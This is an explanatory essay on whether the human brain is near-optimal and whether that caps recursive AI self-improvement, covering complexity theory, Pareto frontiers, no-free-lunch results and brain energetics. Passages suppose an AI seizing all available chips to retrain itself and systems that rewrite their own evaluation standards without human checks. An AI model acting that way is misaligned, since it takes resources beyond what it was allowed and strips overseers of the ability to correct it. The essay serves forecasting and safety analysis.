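# Is the human brain algorithmically optimal, and does that limit how much better AI can get?

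## The argument that the brain marks a limit

The human brain is close to algorithmically optimal if no other design could get much more learning and thought from the same energy, time and experience. Some engineers and neuroscientists think that little improvement is possible, while others think that the brain falls short of the best possible design by a factor of thousands or millions. The dispute matters for forecasts of artificial intelligence because AI systems now help to write the software of their successors. If the brain marks a limit and AI software is already close to it, these systems will soon run out of improvements. If the brain does not mark a limit, an AI system might become far more capable on the chips it already has.

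### Hardware, algorithms and data

The performance of a learning system depends on its hardware, its algorithms and its data. Hardware is the physical machinery, such as the chips in a data centre or the neurons in a brain and the synapses that connect them. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, such as the school method for long division, and the same algorithm can run on very different hardware. Data are what the system learns from. For a child these are sights, sounds and conversation, and for a language model they are mostly text.

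In a system that learns, "algorithm" can mean either the rule that turns experience into skill or a skill learned that way, such as a method for doing sums or planning an experiment. Much of the evidence about the brain's efficiency concerns its machinery and its learning rule. Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022) examines the brain's energy use, size, speed, circuits and need for data, but not how well its learned algorithms suit important tasks.

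Researchers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. The totals are so large that people compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so a difference of six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million. Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023) estimates that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 took perhaps 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and that a high-end chip of the time could perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP each second. At that rate, training GPT-4 would have taken some 300 years on one chip, or about twelve days on ten thousand chips running at full speed.

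A better algorithm has the same effect as extra hardware. If a new training method reaches the old level of performance with a tenth of the FLOP, the same chips can do work that used to take ten times as many. Forecasters track this with effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date.

Cannell writes the relation as a product. The intelligence that a system can reach is at most

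intelligence per FLOP × FLOP per joule × joules

and a second product, with dollars in place of joules, gives another ceiling. The lower of the two applies. "Intelligence" here means the power to shape events, which Cannell measures by how much information an agent's possible actions carry about the future states of the world. Better software raises the first factor, better chips raise the second, and a larger supply of electricity or money raises the third. The argument about self-improving software concerns the first.

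### How running time grows

Algorithms differ mainly in how their running time grows with the size of the problem. Looking for one name in an unsorted list of n names takes up to n steps. Comparing every name with every other takes roughly n² steps. Trying every possible selection of names takes 2ⁿ steps, because each name is either in or out, so each additional name doubles the count.

| n | n² | 2ⁿ | Time for 2ⁿ steps at a billion per second |
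|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | about a microsecond |
| 20 | 400 | about a million | about a millisecond |
| 50 | 2,500 | about 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | about 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

Faster hardware helps some of these methods much more than others. In the same amount of time, a machine that is a thousand times faster can handle a list a thousand times longer if the method takes n steps, and about 32 times longer if it takes n² steps. If the method takes 2ⁿ steps, the list can grow by only about ten names.

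Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies such growth. Computer scientists call running times like n, n² and n³ polynomial and, as a rule of thumb, treat them as manageable. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if no algorithm can find one that quickly. Every problem in P is therefore also in NP.

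A standard example is 3-SAT. It involves a row of switches and a list of conditions, each of which mentions three switches, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 9 is on". The task is to determine whether some setting of the switches meets every condition. Checking a proposed setting takes one pass through the list, but n switches have 2ⁿ settings, and no known algorithm solves the problem in polynomial time for every list. 3-SAT is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Whether P and NP are the same class remains open, though most complexity theorists have long expected that they differ. These classifications normally describe the worst case, the hardest input of a given size, which may be unlike the inputs people meet in practice.

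### Recursive self-improvement

The mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) is the classic statement of how machines might improve themselves. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

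This loop, in which AI systems design better AI systems that then do the designing, is now usually called recursive self-improvement. Parts of it already operate. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the AI model Claude had written 80% of the code that its developer, Anthropic, was adding to its software. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic's models had improved as much on benchmarks in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI assistance. People still choose the direction of the research. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all of them describe systems that improve against a fixed outside standard, such as a set of software tests. Systems that also rewrite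 the standard, with no person checking the result, are rare.

Hardware can also be part of the loop. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought distinguishes between AI that writes better software, AI that designs better chips, and AI and robots that manufacture more chips. Software can change much faster than new chips and factories can be produced, so the most abrupt scenario is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates through better software alone while the amount of hardware stays fixed. The claim that the brain marks a limit is an argument against this scenario.

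### The four premises

The argument relies on the idea of a frontier, which is the set of designs that nobody can improve on one measure, such as speed, without making them worse on another, such as energy use.

1. The brain is near the frontier for general cognition.
2. AI algorithms are near the same frontier, or can only converge on it.
3. Lower bounds on learning and planning stop anything from going far past that frontier with the same resources. (A lower bound is a proof that every algorithm of a stated kind needs at least a certain amount of time, memory or data.)
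4. Self-improvement through software can go only as far as the room that remains.

Conclusion: an AI system that improves its own software soon stalls.

Cannell comes closest to defending the whole argument, although the part about lower bounds draws more on other writers. Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* concludes that the brain is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine could be with 10 watts of power, a radius of about 10 centimetres and some ten billion moments of experience to learn from. Some neuroscientists reach a similar view from the properties of nerve cells. According to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, several lines of research suggest that adding neurons or speeding up the signals between them to make an animal cleverer would soon run into physical limits. Simon Laughlin, a theoretical neuroscientist at Cambridge, traces those limits to thermodynamic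 links between information, noise and energy.

Even if the brain is efficient, AI could still improve a great deal if its software lay far behind the brain, because a self-improving system could close the whole gap. The argument therefore also needs AI algorithms to be close to the brain's, and Cannell thinks they are because evolution and AI research converged on similar solutions. Evolution tried out neural circuits for hundreds of millions of years and reached similar designs in distant lineages. AI researchers, searching faster, then arrived at the same general method, a network of simple units that adjusts its connections to update its model of the world on new evidence, approximately as probability theory prescribes. Cannell thinks that large networks of this kind are "probably about as good as it gets". Video games serve as a precedent. Each generation of consoles was more powerful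 than the last, and programmers found out what it could do within a few years, but even a very clever programmer is unlikely to get a modern game engine running on an Atari 2600.

Even if evolution and engineers converged on the same design, both may have got stuck at a mediocre one. Lower bounds would rule this out, because they apply to every algorithm of a given kind, including those nobody has thought of. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* sets out this reasoning in order to reject it. The argument is that most tasks an intelligent agent faces, from planning a route to proving a theorem, belong to difficult classes such as the NP-hard problems, which agents can solve only at small sizes. The best agent would therefore solve problems only slightly larger than its rivals can, and would gain only slightly more by doing so. Since small gains would have small long-term consequences, even superhuman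 AI would change little.

The technologist Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes, applies the same idea to the design of AI. Let "intelligence" mean the ability to do AI research. Suppose that a mind of intelligence 1 can build a mind of intelligence 2, and that the difficulty of building a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. The second mind can do twice as much work as the first, but that is only enough to build a mind of intelligence 2.8. The next one reaches 3.4, and the series approaches 4 but never passes it.

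The last premise is close to arithmetic. If the best possible software is a hundred times as efficient as today's, then no sequence of redesigns can gain more than a factor of a hundred on the same chips. Cannell concludes in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) that unless the brain is inefficient in both its hardware and its software, there is "little to no room for recursive self improvement". Cannell also argues that speed is limited, because a new design must be trained before it can do anything, and training takes computation. In 2023 the world had fewer than a million high-end AI chips, which together could perform about 10²⁶ FLOP a day. If training a system of human ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP and each further level takes ten times more, then an AI that seized all of those chips would not quite get one level past human ability in a week.

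The argument is compatible with machines becoming smarter than people. Its premises apply only to comparisons between designs that use the same resources, and AI developers can give a machine far more energy and hardware than a human body can give a brain. Cannell expects AI systems that think much faster than people, never die and keep learning indefinitely.

### The main parties

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued for decades that a self-improving AI could suddenly surpass humanity. He thinks the brain's hardware and software are both far from their limits. In a passage of *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that Cannell quotes at length, Yudkowsky says the brain's computation is roughly half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows and its software is at under 1% of the theoretical maximum. In *Is "intelligence"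 a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that AI may meet bottlenecks and plateaus, but see no reason why these should be close to the human range.

Cannell, an engineer with a background in neuroscience, deep learning and graphics chips, argues that the brain is near the limits for conventional hardware, based partly on a calculation of its energy use. Cannell considers a sudden takeoff possible but unlikely, because it would require a radically different design that is fully general, vastly more efficient on existing chips and so hard to find that nobody has come near it. In a footnote to *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell concedes that a few orders of magnitude of improvement may remain in places, but suspects that developers will need much of that just to build powerful general AI.

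Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought think AI software has large but finite room to improve. They estimate that better software could still increase effective compute by about twelve orders of magnitude before progress levels off. They note that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before then.

### What follows for forecasts

Cannell argues that if the brain is six orders of magnitude from the practical physical limits, chips can keep improving by about that much after they match it. That is perhaps two decades of progress at the 2022 pace, though AIs designing chips could make it much faster. If the brain is already near the limits, engineers will have used up most of the possible improvement by the time they match it, and further progress will be slower.

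The same reasoning applies to software. If the argument holds, AI systems that reach human ability will find little left to improve in their own code. Further progress will depend on chips, electricity and data, whose supply grows over months and years, so governments and companies will have time to see what is coming and correct mistakes. If the argument fails, AI could improve a great deal without any new hardware. After a millionfold gain in software efficiency, a data centre that runs a thousand AI researchers could run a billion, or a smaller number of far more capable ones. Cannell considers a sudden gain of this kind the most dangerous scenario under discussion, because people would get only one chance to make such a system safe.

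One reader who replied to Cannell expected a result between these outcomes, with software alone yielding one to three orders of magnitude before progress had to wait for new hardware. People and AI systems would work together on the first few generations of self-improvement, which would take some months each, and the total gain might be a hundredfold in six to twelve months. Cannell set out to refute a scenario in which the gain is ten thousandfold or more in the first few days.

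## What it means for a mind to be Pareto-optimal

The claim that the brain is near a Pareto frontier uses an idea named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Engineers apply it when improving one feature of a design makes another worse. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* uses cars as an example, since a heavier car protects its passengers better but burns more fuel.

### Dominance and the frontier

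One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. If s₁, s₂, … are the measures, each arranged so that a higher score is better, then design a dominates design b when

sᵢ(a) ≥ sᵢ(b) for every i, and sᵢ(a) > sᵢ(b) for at least one i.

A design is Pareto-optimal, or on the frontier, if no available design dominates it. Imagine four systems that identify birds in photographs:

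| System | Accuracy | Energy per photograph | Time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20 joules | 2 seconds |
| B | 97% | 400 joules | 1 second |
| C | 88% | 25 joules | 3 seconds |
| D | 70% | 5 joules | 6 seconds |

System A dominates C because it is more accurate, runs faster and uses less energy. No system dominates B, which is the most accurate and the fastest of the four, or D, which uses the least energy. No system dominates A either, because B needs twenty times the energy and D is slower and less accurate. The frontier therefore consists of A, B and D.

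A design can be on the frontier and still be rather bad. D is on it despite getting three birds in ten wrong, though most birdwatchers would prefer C, which is off it. To choose among A, B and D, a buyer has to decide how much energy, time and accuracy matter relative to one another. A natural way to measure how near a design is to the frontier is by how much of a resource a rival design could save without doing worse on anything else. By that measure C is close, because A uses only a fifth less energy and a third less time.

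The result depends on three choices:

- **The tasks.** If the photographs were taken at dusk, C might turn out to be the most accurate system and join the frontier.
- **The resources counted.** If electricity were free, B would dominate the other three.
- **The designs allowed.** If an inventor built a system as fast and accurate as A that used 10 joules, A would drop off the frontier without having changed at all.

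Cannell's statements differ on what the brain is being compared with. *Brain Efficiency* compares it with any conventional learning machine, but *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* compares it only with the kinds of intelligence that could be built out of biological cells. Cannell adds that being Pareto-optimal does not make the brain perfectly optimised for intelligence, or put it near the energy limits of reversible computers, hypothetical machines that avoid the heat released by erasing information.

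The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it has less bearing on AI. A brain has to grow from cells, pass through a birth canal and live on the food an animal can find. Chip designers face none of these constraints. We can draw conclusions about chips from the brain's efficiency only where both face the same physical limits.

### Why the tasks must be restricted

"General cognition" suggests that the tasks should include everything. Two mathematical results show that the claim then becomes empty.

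The first is the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published for learning in 1996 and, with William Macready, for search in 1997. It states that all learning algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose a learner knows whether each of several mushroom species is poisonous and must now judge ten new species. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible answer keys for the ten, and all of them fit what the learner has already seen. Each new species is poisonous in exactly half of the keys, so any guess about it is right in half of them, and the learner's average score over all the keys is five out of ten. A careful botanist would get the same average as someone who flipped a coin or reversed all the botanist's answers.

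Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, derives the result from a formula for the expected performance of an algorithm A:

expected performance of A = Σ P(f) × (performance of A on f), summed over all problems f,

where P(f) is the probability of meeting problem f. The probabilities describe the world and the performances describe the algorithm, so an algorithm does well if it is good at the problems that are common. If every problem is equally likely, P(f) is the same number throughout, and the sum of the performances that remains is the same for every algorithm. The theorem counts only performance on new cases, since a learner could otherwise score by memorising old ones. For learning it also needs some conditions on how errors are scored, which simple right-or-wrong marking meets.

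Researchers commonly choose between learning methods by cross-validation, which tests each method on data held back from its training and keeps the best. Wolpert compares this with "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the worst, and finds that the two do equally well on average over all problems.

If each problem counts as a separate measure and every learner's scores add up to the same total, a learner that does better than another on one problem must do worse on some other problem. No learner therefore dominates any other, so all of them are Pareto-optimal, including the one that always keeps the worst method.

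The uniform average is a tool for finding out which assumptions a method relies on. Wolpert does not suggest that the world presents all problems equally often. To justify a method, one has to say something about which problems are common. Pointing out that real problems are unevenly distributed is not enough, because algorithms tie again when averaged over all possible distributions.

Fairly mild restrictions on the set of problems are enough to make some search algorithms better than others on average. Igel and Toussaint report in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all search algorithms perform equally well on average over a finite set of equally likely problems only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the values in any problem always produces another problem in the set. Maps of hilly country don't form such a set, because neighbouring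 points on a map have similar heights and shuffling the heights would destroy that smoothness. An algorithm that exploits the smoothness can therefore beat random search on these maps. Igel and Toussaint also report that sets closed under permutation are a negligible share of all possible sets and that practical problems are unlikely to form one. For functions of real numbers, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that algorithms no longer perform equally well on average, except in a few extreme cases.

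### Every policy is Pareto-optimal in some company

The second result concerns agents that act as well as learn. At each step, an agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that determines the next action from everything that has happened so far. Marcus Hutter designed a theoretical agent called AIXI, which considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives more weight to simpler ones and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but Hutter proved that it is Pareto-optimal over all these environments, which seemed to set it apart from other agents.

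Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that every other policy is Pareto-optimal over them too, even one that does nothing. Their proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some rival dominates a given policy. The two must then act differently after some particular history of events.
2. Construct an environment that replays this history and then watches the next action. If the agent does what the given policy would do, it receives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. If it does anything else, it receives 0 forever.
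3. This environment is computable, because the program needs to store only one finite history and one action.
4. The given policy does better there than its rival, so the rival does not dominate it after all.

Leike and Hutter call these tailored worlds "buddy environments". They are simple enough that the result also holds for much smaller classes than all computable environments, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends it to policies that act partly at random. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes a related point about Hutter's agent. Nobody would want to ride in a car driven by that agent. Google's self-driving software is a much better driver on Earth, even though it would do worse than the agent in environments unrelated to driving.

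An alternative to Pareto-optimality is to average an agent's performance over all computable environments, weighted towards the simple ones, but the resulting ranking depends on the programming language used to describe the environments. Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed this average as a definition of intelligence. The language determines which environments count as simple, and Leike and Hutter proved that changing it can reverse the ranking. For any computable policy, there is a permissible weighting under which it scores almost the maximum. This weighting puts most of the weight on an environment that gives no further reward once the agent departs from that policy.

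All of these constructions rely on a single action with permanent consequences. Leike and Hutter point out that the problem does not arise in a class of environments where the agent can see the full state of its surroundings and can always get back from any state to any other. An agent that updates its beliefs by probability theory and looks ever further ahead will come arbitrarily close to the best possible performance there, because no mistake is final. Similarly, it is meaningful to call the brain optimal or suboptimal only for a stated range of tasks, such as those that human ancestors faced or those that modern employers pay for. The answer may well differ between these two ranges.

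### Doing the best with a given machine

Two research programmes have given a more exact meaning to the idea that the brain does as well as it can. The earlier one comes from computer science. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) starts from perfect rationality, the classical ideal of an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected value given what it knows. No real machine can meet this standard in a nontrivial environment, because working out the best action takes time. A chess program that searches to the end of the game will find the right move, but it would take perhaps 10⁵⁰ times longer than the game allows.

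Their alternative, bounded optimality, asks for the best program instead of the best action. For a machine M and a set of environments E, the bounded-optimal program is

l* = the program l, among all those that M can run, that maximises V(l, M, E),

where V is the expected value of what happens when M runs l in E. Such a program always exists. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of different programs, and at least one of them will have the best expected results against a given population of chess players. The definition also fixes everything that the bare claim of Pareto-optimality leaves open, since E supplies the tasks and M supplies both the resources and the permitted designs. V settles how much speed is worth in terms of accuracy.

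Russell and Subramanian use a small example to show how the best program depends on circumstances. They imagine three decision rules. One takes 2 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.2, another takes 5 seconds for 0.5, and the last takes 7 seconds for 0.7. If the answer is due after exactly 8 seconds, the best program runs the 7-second rule. If the deadline may fall at any moment within 10 seconds, that program scores only 0.21 on average, because the deadline usually comes before the rule finishes. Running the 2-second rule and then the 5-second rule scores 0.25, the most that any program can get from these rules.

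Psychologists have applied the same idea to people. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best mental shortcut, or heuristic, for a given brain and situation as

h* = the heuristic h, among all those the brain can run, that maximises E[u(result)] − E[cost(h)].

Here u is the usefulness of the resulting decision and E is the expected value. The cost covers the time and mental resources the heuristic takes from other uses. Someone who wants to win at least $5 and has seven gambles to choose from may take the second one without looking at the rest. They might miss a better gamble, but could still be making the best use of limited attention. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, childhood development and learning have already mostly solved this maximisation, if only approximately, and that people do not solve it in their heads.

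The main objection is that researchers who are free to choose the resource demands of thinking can make almost any behaviour look optimal. In the last step of Lieder and Griffiths's method, the researcher revises the assumed resource demands and limits if the predictions fail. In a commentary published with their article, the psychologist Dobromir Rahnev argues that for most laboratory tasks it is not hard to find assumptions that make people look nearly rational. For example, people often give too little weight to probabilities an experimenter tells them. The same data can fit either bad reasoning or perfect reasoning from a distorted internal picture of the probabilities. In another commentary, Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs complain that the approach does not restrict what may count as a limit, which invites "just-so" stories.

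Lieder and Griffiths reply that the costs are real properties of the brain. They say researchers should measure these costs independently where possible, and otherwise judge a model by how well it predicts behaviour it was not built to explain. They admit that such measurements are difficult and that their models can be hard to refute in practice. But the theory can fail a test, as it did in some perception experiments where people gathered more evidence before deciding than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy required. The objection is therefore strongest against studies that estimate the costs from the same behaviour they try to explain.

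Even strong evidence that people are resource-rational would not establish the first premise of the argument about AI. Resource-rational analysis takes the brain's basic operations and the resources they use as given, and considers only the heuristics that this brain can run. Lieder and Griffiths say that whether evolution should have given people better brains is a separate question. For example, a person could make perfect use of a working memory that holds four items, while a brain that held forty might still be possible with the same resources.

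### Why a frontier is not a ceiling

Even if the brain is on the frontier, a design that uses more resources could still outperform it. Russell and Subramanian describe a general-purpose program, built from the same three rules, that needs no information about when the deadline is likely to fall. It wastes some time by running the 2-second rule twice before starting the 7-second one. But on a machine four times as fast, its answer at every moment is at least as good as that of the optimal program on the original machine. With the random deadline described above, it averages about 0.55 on the faster machine, more than twice the 0.25 that was the best possible on the original.

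The brain runs on about 20 watts (Cannell's calculation assumes 10). A one-gigawatt data centre could power 50 million 20-watt devices as efficient as the brain. Together they would not be equivalent to one mind 50 million times as clever, and some problems are hard to divide among many workers. But the operator could also use the power to run fewer, larger systems, or to run systems faster.

Statements that the brain is optimal can therefore mean at least three things:

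- **Best at fixed resources:** nothing else does better with 20 watts, the same volume and the same experience.
- **Best at any resources:** nothing does better, however large it is and however much energy it uses.
- **Best per unit of resource:** nothing gets more done per watt at any scale.

Hardly anyone believes that the brain would outperform every other possible mind, whatever resources the other mind had. The other two claims, that nothing does more with the brain's resources and that nothing does more per unit of resource, are easy to confuse, but the first can be true while the second is false. Suppose that a brain solves 20 problems a day on 20 watts and that no other 20-watt device solves more. A machine that needs 2,000 watts to run at all might solve 10,000 a day. The brain would still be the best 20-watt device, but the larger machine would solve five times as many problems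 per watt.

Such economies of scale are common in computing, where some methods have large overheads and are worth using only on big problems. The best software for a gigawatt data centre may therefore be nothing like the best software for a 20-watt brain. Even if AI software were already as efficient as the brain, it could still improve a lot if other software could get much more out of each unit of computation at larger scales.

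## The brain's energy use, size and speed against physical limits

Ordinary computers erase information as they work, and physics sets a minimum energy for erasing each bit. Dividing the brain's power use by this minimum gives the number of bits per second that a perfectly efficient computer of this kind could erase with the same power.

### The Landauer limit

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the minimum in 1961. The derivation rests on the second law of thermodynamics, which says that total entropy cannot fall:

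1. A memory cell that holds an unknown bit may be in either of two states, 0 or 1. Erasing the bit means setting the cell to 0 whatever it held before, which leaves one possible state.
2. Entropy equals k ln W, where W is the number of possible states and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Halving W lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2.
3. The surroundings must therefore gain at least k ln 2 of entropy.
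4. At temperature T, that gain takes at least kT ln 2 of heat.

At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the theoretical minimum energy needed to erase one bit, kT ln 2, is 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain uses 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, which would be enough for about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second at that minimum.

### Counting the brain's operations

The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. If each receives about one signal a second, the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic operations a second, and each operation uses as much energy as erasing 7 to 70 million bits at the thermodynamic limit. Yudkowsky claims a smaller gap, with the brain about half a million times less efficient than the limit. The two estimates agree if one synaptic operation has to erase 14 to 140 bits.

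The ratio depends heavily on what counts as an operation. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, tried several ways of counting, which give these results for a 20-watt brain:

| What counts as one operation | Operations per second | Energy per operation, in multiples of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no decision each time a neuron fires | 10¹¹ | about 70 billion |
| A signal arriving at a synapse | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 7 to 70 million |
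| A FLOP in a detailed simulation of every synapse | 10²¹ | about 7 |

The last row assumes that each synapse does as much computation as a simulation of its electrical currents, which takes 1.2 million FLOP per second. A simpler model of a neuron needs about a hundredth of that, which would put the brain about 100 times further from the limit. Sandberg remarks that people can get any energy figure they like by choosing how many operations to assume.

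Another approach is to estimate how much computation would be enough to do what people can do. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. Modelling the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance might take 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10%.

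Estimates based on parts of the brain vary even more. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina's work takes about 10⁹ calculations a second, which scales up to between 10¹² and 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. Neural networks trained to predict the retina's signals use far more computation, which scales up to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰. Carlsmith gives this higher range little weight because those networks may use much more computation than the retina's task requires. All of these figures estimate how much computation is enough, and a better method might need far less.

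### The energy of a reliable switch

Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* argues that the Landauer limit is the wrong standard for a working machine, and derives a more realistic minimum energy step by step. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, published in 2023 under the name DaemonicSigil, disputes several of those steps.

Cannell first considers errors caused by heat. Heat makes particles jostle at random, which can flip a bit unless an energy barrier holds it in place. At room temperature the Landauer limit is about 0.02 electronvolts (one electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules), and a switch that uses only this much energy fails almost half the time. At 0.1 electronvolts it fails about one time in a hundred, and at 1 electronvolt almost never. Switching a bit reliably therefore takes around 50 times the Landauer limit.

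DaemonicSigil replies that a machine can recover part of the energy that held the bit in place, so only the original 0.02 electronvolts has to turn into heat, however reliable the bit is. The physicist Michael Frank makes this point in a paper that Cannell had cited for the higher figure. Cannell answers that ordinary chips and brains lose the whole amount as heat each time, and that Frank was describing hypothetical reversible computers.

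### The cost of sending signals

Both chips and brains consist mostly of wiring. *Brain Efficiency* treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, that pass a bit along and each lose at least as much energy as one switch. At 1 electronvolt per tile, this comes to roughly 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per bit per millimetre. Accepting more errors and correcting them might reduce this to 10 femtojoules. Wires in real chips use about as much energy as this model predicts. The same formula gives about 1 watt for the brain, if its nerve fibres carry an average of 10 bits a second over a total length of about a million kilometres.

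Thermodynamics sets no minimum for moving a bit, however. DaemonicSigil gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell accepts that light and superconducting wires can carry signals with almost no loss, but considers them impractical for the short connections inside a chip.

The physicist Steven Byrnes argues in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023) that even ordinary wires have no such limit, because the voltage on a short wire rises along its whole length at once and nothing copies the bit from tile to tile. Chips lose so much energy in their wires because transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch, while a signal on a wire would be readable at about 0.7 millivolts. The loss grows with the square of the voltage, so using the higher voltage for both makes the loss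 in the wires nearly six orders of magnitude larger than it needs to be. Engineers could avoid this with tiny voltage converters or new kinds of switch, but Byrnes thinks that making these work in commercial chips would be very hard, though not impossible.

*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) gives a worked example that is harder for Cannell to answer. A 100-metre coaxial cable could in theory carry 160 billion bits a second while losing about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, some 200 times less than Cannell's lower figure. This shows that the tile model is not a law of physics, although the cable is too thick to fit in a chip or a skull. The model matches real chips because of how engineers currently build them.

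### Multiplying at a synapse

When a signal reaches a synapse, the synapse in effect multiplies it by the strength of the connection. Cannell assumes that the more precise synapses do this to about 8 bits, enough to distinguish 256 levels. A synapse represents the result as a number of charged particles, which fluctuates randomly. With N particles, the typical error is about 1/√N of the total, so distinguishing 256 levels takes about 256², or 65,000, particles. Cannell's fuller calculation gives about 100,000.

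An operation that uses 100,000 particles at the brain's voltage of around 70 millivolts takes roughly 7,000 electronvolts. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second, the whole brain would use 0.1 to 1 watt. Cannell finds it encouraging that about 100,000 ions cross the membrane when a real synapse transmits a signal.

A commenter on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023) found it hard to believe that the energy used by a synapse could be anywhere near the physical minimum. Each signal involves about 10,000 molecules of neurotransmitter, which the cell must then recapture, and thousands of ions, which it must pump back out. Each step releases heat that the cell cannot recover. Cannell replied that the large numbers of molecules and ions provide the precision, and that a synapse also has to store its strength and adjust it as the brain learns.

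The minimum energy therefore depends heavily on how precise synapses need to be, because each additional bit of precision takes four times as many particles. Cannell cites measurements of about 5 bits in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, which would make the minimum 64 times lower than at 8 bits. Cannell accepts that most synapses are less precise than 8 bits, but argues that the precise ones use most of the energy.

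DaemonicSigil also questions why the multiplication has to be analogue. A digital device could multiply two 8-bit numbers and erase its 16 input bits using about 0.3 electronvolts, about 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure. That is the minimum for an ideal device, and a conventional multiplier would use more because it also erases bits at many intermediate steps. Cannell thinks digital circuits outperform analogue ones only from around 8 bits, because digital circuits need many transistors and connecting wires.

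Carlsmith's figures suggest an answer between these two. If multipliers of current design used only the Landauer minimum for each erasure, 20 watts would allow about 10¹⁹ operations a second. If each erasure took 1 electronvolt, which Cannell argues is necessary for reliability, the total would fall to about 2 × 10¹⁷. This is still 200 to 2,000 times the brain's rate of synaptic operations, although wires, memory and learning could use up much of the difference.

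### Size, heat and speed

Cannell estimates that the brain's radius is probably ten times larger than its parts require, and at most a hundred times. A smaller brain would save energy because its wires would be shorter, but it would have less surface through which to lose heat. Cannell puts the brain's heat output at 10 watts, which leaves through about 0.01 square metres of surface. That is 1,000 watts per square metre, about as intense as bright sunlight, and without cooling it would heat the surface to around 100 °C.

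A brain with a tenth of the radius and the same power would have a hundredth of the surface area from which to radiate heat. Radiated heat grows with the fourth power of temperature, so the brain's temperature would rise by a factor of 100^¼, or about 3.2, to nearly 1,200 kelvin. With a hundredth of the radius, it would reach about 3,750 kelvin. These figures assume that heat leaves only by radiation. Blood cools a real brain, and engineers can pump much colder liquid past a chip, so the temperatures show why cooling matters but do not set a minimum size.

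Heat also limits speed. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, while chips run at around a billion cycles a second. According to *Brain Efficiency*, switches at the brain's low voltage could still run a thousand times faster than neurons, but energy use rises in proportion to speed. A brain-like device that uses 10 watts at a thousand cycles a second would use 10 kilowatts at a million and 10 megawatts at a billion. With only 10 watts, a designer has to choose between a large, slow memory and a small, fast one. Cannell thinks the large memory is more useful, because a learning machine needs somewhere to keep what it has experienced.

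A data centre can easily supply 10 megawatts. A machine the size of a head could not shed that much heat, but an AI developer could spread the machine over a building and accept longer signal delays between its parts.

Cannell concludes that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the energy limit for a computer of its size, and within a few orders of magnitude of the limit for a computer of any size.

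### What the 2023 contest settled

Cannell replied to DaemonicSigil that the claim had only ever been about conventional computers, and agreed to say so more consistently. Cannell added that reversible computers might never be practical at room temperature and that hardly anyone was working on them.

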